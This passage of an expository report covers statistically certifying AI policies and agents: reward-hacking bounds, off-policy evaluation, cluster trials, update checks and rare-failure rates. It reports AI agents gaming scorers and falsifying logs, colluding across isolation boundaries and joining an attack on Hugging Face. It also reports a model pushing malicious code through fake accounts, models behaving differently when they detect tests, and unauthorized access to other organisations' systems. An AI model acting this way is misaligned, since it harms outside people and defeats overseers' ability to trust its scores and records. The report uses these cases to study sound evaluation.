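A score that tracks welfare under current practice may stop doing so once a developer trains a policy to maximize it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator. When self-driving cars behave like human drivers, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes. But an algorithm trained to maximize average speed made the cars block motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

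They call a score an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r, above zero, across the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the true reward is welfare and the base policy is the status quo, reward hacking is a negative gain. Their theorem bounds the gain from below:

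gain/σ ≥ (1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, and g is the increase in the proxy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. The divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. It is the ratio of each action's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's actions, minus 1.

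The proxy is the sum of a part that tracks the true reward and a part that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. The uncorrelated part can raise the proxy by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any increase beyond that must come from the true reward.

The bound shows why stronger optimization requires a better proxy. Suppose the clinic's current model writes many drafts for each caller, and a new policy sends only drafts with scores in the top half. Such drafts become twice as common, so χ² is 2 − 1 = 1. If scores follow the same normal distribution for every caller, the bound certifies a gain only above these correlations:

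| Drafts the policy may send | Increase in score (SD) | χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |

Welfare may still improve at lower correlations, but the bound cannot rule out a loss.

An organisation can estimate r by measuring true outcomes for a sample of its current replies, so r is easier to check than a cap on hidden confounding. But the theorem treats r, g and χ² as known, and χ² is hard to estimate for text because it depends on the same probability ratios as reweighting. In Landesberg and Narayan's data, changing only the model's instructions reduced the effective sample size to 0.6%, which implies a χ² of about 165. At that χ², even with a correlation of 0.99, the score would have to rise by 1.8 standard deviations before the organisation could certify any gain.

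The theorem also requires the new policy to do only things the base policy sometimes did. Otherwise, the true reward of any new behaviour could be arbitrarily low without affecting the correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the bound to design a training penalty that grows with χ². The table shows the median true reward over five runs; higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

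| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

Optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every task, and adding the penalty reversed this. However, the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who cannot measure the true reward would not know which strength to choose. For language models, the "true" reward was a larger model of human preferences, which the researchers found policies could also exploit if they optimized it hard enough.

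The insulin task also shows why the penalty should compare the situations that policies reach, as well as their actions. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the base policy but pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalizing only differences in actions did not improve on the base policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound on the gain, in the same units, is r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²). With r = 0.8, g = 0.5 and χ² = 0.5, it certifies a gain of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.095 under the earlier bound. Both bounds are positive under the same condition, so the newer one certifies larger gains but no additional policies. It also has the same restriction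 on new behaviour.

### Evaluating agents from their logs

Agents that hold conversations or use tools raise these problems as well as those of making decisions over many steps. One response is to evaluate only a few simple choices within each step. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a coach that could search the web, run code and send email. Seven students rated 280 of its replies. The researchers reweighted the logs to compare policies for when to use tools.

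Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). This result depends on the weights in the total, which were heaviest on satisfaction for users with low health literacy and on tool success for the others. Before weighting, never using a tool scored higher on both parts of the reward: user satisfaction, and a measure of tool success and engagement.

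The average also hid possible harm to one group of users. Constant tool use lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. But the study divided seven people into four such groups, so each estimate rests on about two people.

Ozolcer and Bae had to reconstruct the probability that the coach would use each tool and assume no hidden confounding. They also evaluated each turn separately, so a search that annoyed the user would not count against the policy if it lowered only later ratings. They do not claim an unbiased estimate of long-run value.

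Another approach learns a simulator of the environment from the logs and runs the new agent in it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests this on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. The new agents differed so much from the logged ones that probability ratios for whole sequences spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The simulator's rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings, compared with 0.48 for the best standard method.

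This test was fairly easy because, in five of the six comparisons, the candidates were five versions of one agent, with between 0% and 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. Recognising that an agent gets worse when half its actions are random is much easier than detecting a 3-point gain over current practice. With only five versions, the correlations were also imprecise, and the 95% interval for one household comparison ran from −0.91 to 1.00.

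The simulator must correctly predict how the environment responds to actions that are rare in the logs, and researchers cannot confirm those predictions from the logs. Its errors can also build up from step to step, and the researchers have no bound on the total. They tested the rankings but not the accuracy of the estimated values, so the method cannot certify a gain.

They suggest using the simulator to rank candidates and spending a small budget on live tests of the best ones. If the clinic then certifies the chosen agent with a fresh randomized trial, a poor simulator might cause the clinic to miss a better agent but would not invalidate the certificate.

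## Which assumptions are hardest to defend for capable AI agents?

A fresh randomized trial can certify an agent only if the trial's assumptions hold. These assumptions are usually easy to accept for a written triage rule. A capable AI agent can break them by exchanging information with its copies, by behaving differently when it detects a test, or by causing losses too rare for the trial to reveal. The assumptions about behaviour outside the test and about rare losses are probably the hardest to defend, because a trial that finds no problems is only weak evidence for either.

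### Do copies of an agent affect each other?

Suppose the clinic assigns half its callers to copies of an agent and half to the written rule, and the agents learn to book the earliest same-day slots. Of the agents' callers, 73% recover, compared with 68% of the others, who get later slots, for an estimated gain of 5 points. But if the agents handled every caller, they would compete for the same slots. Recovery might then be 70.5%, half a point above the 70% that the written rule achieves on its own.

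Agents can also interfere with each other by communicating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through shared software, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, so they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. An agent's score then depends on what the other agents do, and the average score does not show how one agent would perform alone.

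The records were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents made the log show a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale.

The usual remedy for interference is to randomize whole clusters, such as clinics, instead of individual callers. A health service could assign 20 clinics to the agent and 20 to the written rule, each with its own appointments and computer system. The measured effect then includes competition for slots within a clinic.

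This takes more data. With 100 callers per clinic, each group has 2,000 callers, as in the clinic's first trial. But if differences between clinics account for 2% of the variation in recovery, the variance of the estimated gain rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, which raises its standard error from 1.43 to 2.5 points. The lower bound on an estimated 3-point gain then falls from +0.65 to −1.1 points. Adding callers at the same clinics can't bring the standard error below 2.0 points. The service would need about 60 clinics per group to bring it back to 1.43 points.

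The clusters also have to be separate, but the agents at OpenAI communicated across boundaries that should have isolated them. An auditor could place a unique, harmless piece of information in one cluster and check whether it turns up in another. Finding it there would show that the clusters are not isolated, but if it doesn't turn up, the agents may still have a channel that the auditor missed.

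Copies of one model can fail together without communicating. This causes no bias if the cases are independent, since the trial is meant to evaluate that one model. Shared failures matter when a single event affects every copy, such as a misleading change to a web page they all read. A one-month trial at 40 clinics covers only one month of such events, so spreading the same number of callers over a year would give better evidence.

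### Does the agent behave the same way outside the test?

Unlike a written rule, a language model may be able to react to being in a trial. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The test ran with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, so 9 in 43 does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

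UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the scenario but more often said that they were being tested. The improvement could be due to better training or to the models recognizing the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

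The explanation matters for a certificate. Suppose a model does harm in 2% of test runs and recognises the test in 60% of them. If it never does harm when it recognises a test, it does harm in 2/40 = 5% of the other runs, and perhaps in 5% of real cases. If it instead recognises the test in 95% of runs, the same 2% could mean harm in 40% of real cases. If it recognises every test, no number of test runs can put an upper bound on its failure rate in use. The evaluator then has the same lack of overlap as a clinic whose written rule never varied.

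The evidence on how much recognition changes behaviour is mixed. In the replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model's reasoning often described the targets as simulated, for invalid reasons. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

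A model's remarks about being in a test therefore do not reliably show what caused its behaviour. Evaluators cannot dismiss a failure just because the model called the scenario a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence. For the same reason, runs without such remarks are not a reliable sample of how the model would behave when deployed.

Evaluators can try to make tests look like real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. How much this guarantees depends on how accurately the best possible judge could tell the two apart. If that judge, shown a test input or a real one with equal probability, is right with probability a, the agent's failure rates in the two settings can differ by at most 2a − 1.

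If the best judge can spot the test with 55% accuracy, the difference could be 10 percentage points. Limiting it to 0.03 points would require accuracy of at most 50.015%. So realistic tests can help measure common failures but offer little assurance about rare ones. A model's own accuracy at spotting the test is only a lower bound on the best judge's accuracy, and the model might respond to differences it does not report.

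The clinic can avoid most of this problem by randomizing real calls, because the agent then faces real callers during the trial. That is reasonable for a choice between two ordinary visits, but not for finding out whether an agent would attack someone else's computers.

### What is a certificate worth after an update?

A certificate applies to the policy tested in the trial, and an update replaces that policy. The old result is still of some use if the clinic can count how many decisions the update changed. An update that changes the decision in a share d of visits can lower the recovery rate by at most d. Suppose the trial gave a lower bound of 1.9 points on the gain, and the clinic runs both versions on 1,000 stored calls. If 10 decisions change, the 95% upper limit on d is 1.7%, so the new version still gains at least 0.2 points. Each bound can fail in 5% of samples, so the combined conclusion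 holds in at least 90%. If 50 decisions change, the old certificate no longer rules out a loss.

This check works poorly for agents. If an update changes 1% of daily decisions in the clinic's 20-day follow-up software, independently from day to day, it would affect 18% of callers. For an agent that writes its own text or commands, an update may change the output in almost every case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

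Updates may also arrive faster than trials can finish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. By the time a year-long trial ends, people may no longer want to use the model it tested.

Testing every version separately requires the same kind of correction as testing many candidates. Without it, a clinic that tests each of 12 useless updates at the 5% level has a 46% chance of wrongly certifying at least one.

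Comparing each version only with the one before is also risky. If the clinic accepts any update that loses no more than 1 point, ten updates could lower recovery by 10 points without failing any comparison. The clinic could instead keep a random 5% of callers on the written rule permanently. With 10,000 calls a year, that group would have 500 callers, and the yearly comparison would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. Analyzing only the callers on whom the agent and the rule disagree would reduce the standard error to about 1 point. Even then, a small deterioration could go unnoticed for years.

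An agent that keeps notes between cases can change its behavior without any update to the model. The clinic can treat the model and its notes together as the policy and restore the certified notes at fixed intervals, but this erases any useful information the agent has added since the last restoration.

### Rare failures and large losses

A trial can show a higher average outcome and still miss a rare failure that outweighs the gain. If n independent cases contain no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3/n. After 10,000 clean cases, the rate could still be 0.0003. Suppose each failure causes a loss of 1,000 units and the ordinary gain is 0.03 units per case. The expected loss from failures could then be 0.0003 × 1,000 = 0.3 units per case, ten times the gain. To certify an improvement, the clinic has to show that the failure rate is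 below 0.03/1,000 = 0.00003, which takes about 100,000 clean cases.

That number depends on several details. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Situation | Cases needed with no detected failure |
|---|---|
| Failure costs 1,000, gain is 0.03 | 100,000 |
| Gain is certified only as at least 0.019 | 158,000 |
| Monitoring detects half of all failures | 200,000 |
| Current practice already fails in 2 of 100,000 cases | 60,000 |
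| Safeguards limit the cost of a failure to 50 | 5,000 |

A good policy can easily fail this test. A policy that fails on average once in 100,000 cases has an expected loss of 0.01 per case, which is a third of the gain. But it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 cases without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If the 100,000 cases come from 100 batches of 1,000 and agents within a batch can fail together, the clinic has seen only 100 clean batches, and as many as 3% of batches could still go wrong. Agents have failed together in practice, as when 700 of them joined one attack at OpenAI.

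The failures are also hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts that might have involved internet access and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four and no others of similar severity.

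Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, largely because the wider scan included many runs that probably had little opportunity for such an incident. A certificate based on the wider scan would badly understate the risk in runs with internet access.

The clinic needs much less data if it knows where failures occur. If they happen only in calls about chest pain, which make up 1% of the total, then 1,000 chest pain calls without a failure are as informative as 100,000 calls of all kinds without one. But the clinic cannot confirm from those 1,000 calls that all other calls are safe. Limiting what an agent can do is often more dependable. If the agent cannot cancel an ambulance, the clinic does not need to estimate how often it would wrongly cancel one.

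### Should the clinic trust whoever supplies the policy?

The share of approved policies that are useful depends on what suppliers submit as well as on the test. In the earlier example, a health service tested 1,000 policies, and 36% of those it adopted were useless. If AI makes policies so easy to produce that suppliers submit 9,900 useless ones alongside the same 100 better ones, the same test passes 495 useless policies and 80 better ones, so 86% of the approved policies are useless.

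Tetenov would use a stricter test to deter suppliers who know that their policy is useless. If the trial costs $10,000 and the contract is worth $1 million, the test's level would have to be below 1%. The clinic could instead keep the 5% test and charge a submission fee. A useless policy would bring in $50,000 on average under that test, or $40,000 after paying for the trial, so a fee of more than $40,000 would deter its supplier. A supplier with a good policy that has a 50% chance of passing would still expect $500,000 from the contract, so the fee would not deter it.

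Andrews and Chen cite Tetenov's work and a 2024 paper by Stephen Bates and colleagues as exceptions to the weak connection between conventional tests and good decisions. In the 2024 paper, the supplier's reward grows with the strength of the evidence instead of depending on a single pass mark. The regulator sets the rewards so that a supplier with a useless product gets back, on average, no more than it paid to take part. The reward per dollar paid is then an e-value, the same kind of bet that underlies E-certificates.

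These schemes deter only suppliers who know their policy is useless. Suppose a supplier believes its policy has a 20% chance of being better. It expects 0.20 × $500,000 + 0.80 × $50,000 = $140,000, so it will still submit if the trial and fee together cost between $50,000 and $140,000. If such suppliers judge their chances correctly, 29% of their policies that pass will be useless.

The insurance that Andrews and Chen propose tests the supplier's confidence in its own certificate. If $1 million of cover costs $50,000, a supplier whose certificates fail 20% of the time loses an average of $150,000 per policy and should refuse to sell.

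But the clinic has to be able to observe the loss. After adoption, the clinic sees a sample of recoveries rather than the true rate, so the clinic and the supplier could disagree about whether the bound failed. If the clinic rejects the recommendation, it may never observe that policy's loss. A supplier may also be unable to pay after a very large loss, when the clinic would most need the money.

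A buyer can also rely on an outside review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning a failure to act as intended. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Such a review provides useful expert judgement, but unlike a certificate it has no known error rate.

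The terms of a review affect how far it can be trusted. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if suppliers block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look good whatever the truth is. An agreement to publish, signed before the review starts, would prevent this.

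METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the accompanying assessment of research acceleration, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

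Reviewers have incentives too. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, but it acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This concern influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

### Can AI supply the missing assumptions?

All these remedies need further assumptions, such as where failures can occur or how much suppliers know. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025, revised May 2026) doubt that current AI systems will supply these assumptions better than people do. They argue that intelligence in decision-making lies mainly in specifying a realistic set of possible states, without assuming false certainty or ignoring credible information. Calculating faster does not help if the set is wrong.

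The main concern is missing data. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those sampled responded. If we assume nothing about the non-respondents, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. If we assume they resemble respondents, it was 54.4%, and if we assume support in the two groups differs by at most 10 points, it was between roughly 45% and 64%. A larger poll with the same response rate would not show which assumption is right, though follow-up interviews with non-respondents might.

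Dominitz and Manski find that machine-learning research mostly fills such gaps by assuming that data are missing at random among cases with the same recorded characteristics. Recording more characteristics does not necessarily make this assumption true. They also see no good reason to believe that simpler explanations are more likely to be correct. For the clinic, the simplest explanation is that overrides were unrelated to how callers would recover, which is false if nurses reacted to breathlessness.

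Part of this argument applies to any system, however capable. If two states of nature produce data with the same distribution, no system can tell them apart without new data or an assumption.

The claim that current AI will not be better than people at finding credible assumptions is a prediction with weaker support. Dominitz and Manski say they found no machine-learning work that uses weak assumptions to obtain a range instead of a single answer. But Kallus and Zhou, and Hess and colleagues, have developed methods that do this for hidden confounding. AI also contributes much more to research than it did a few years ago. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI's help with research.

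This progress is relevant because AI can help collect new kinds of data. A system that extracts signs of breathlessness from recorded calls, or designs a small experiment among disputed callers, gives the clinic information its old records lacked. Dominitz and Manski accept that a different type of data can solve an identification problem, and that a new form of AI might one day find better ways to decide under uncertainty.

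However, METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where success is usually easier to check than an assumption about outcomes nobody observed. An AI could recommend a cap of 1.4 on hidden confounding, low enough to certify the learned policy from the clinic's records. If the true cap were 2, nobody could discover that from the records.

Researchers could test this ability by giving AI systems and econometricians the data from observational studies for which a randomized trial has not yet reported, asking each for a range of possible effects, and comparing the ranges with the trial results. If the trials were precise and a system's ranges contained the result in all 60 of 60 independent studies, its error rate on studies of that kind would be at most 5%, with 95% confidence. The ranges would also have to be narrow enough to support a decision, because a system could avoid errors by giving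 ranges that cover every possible effect.
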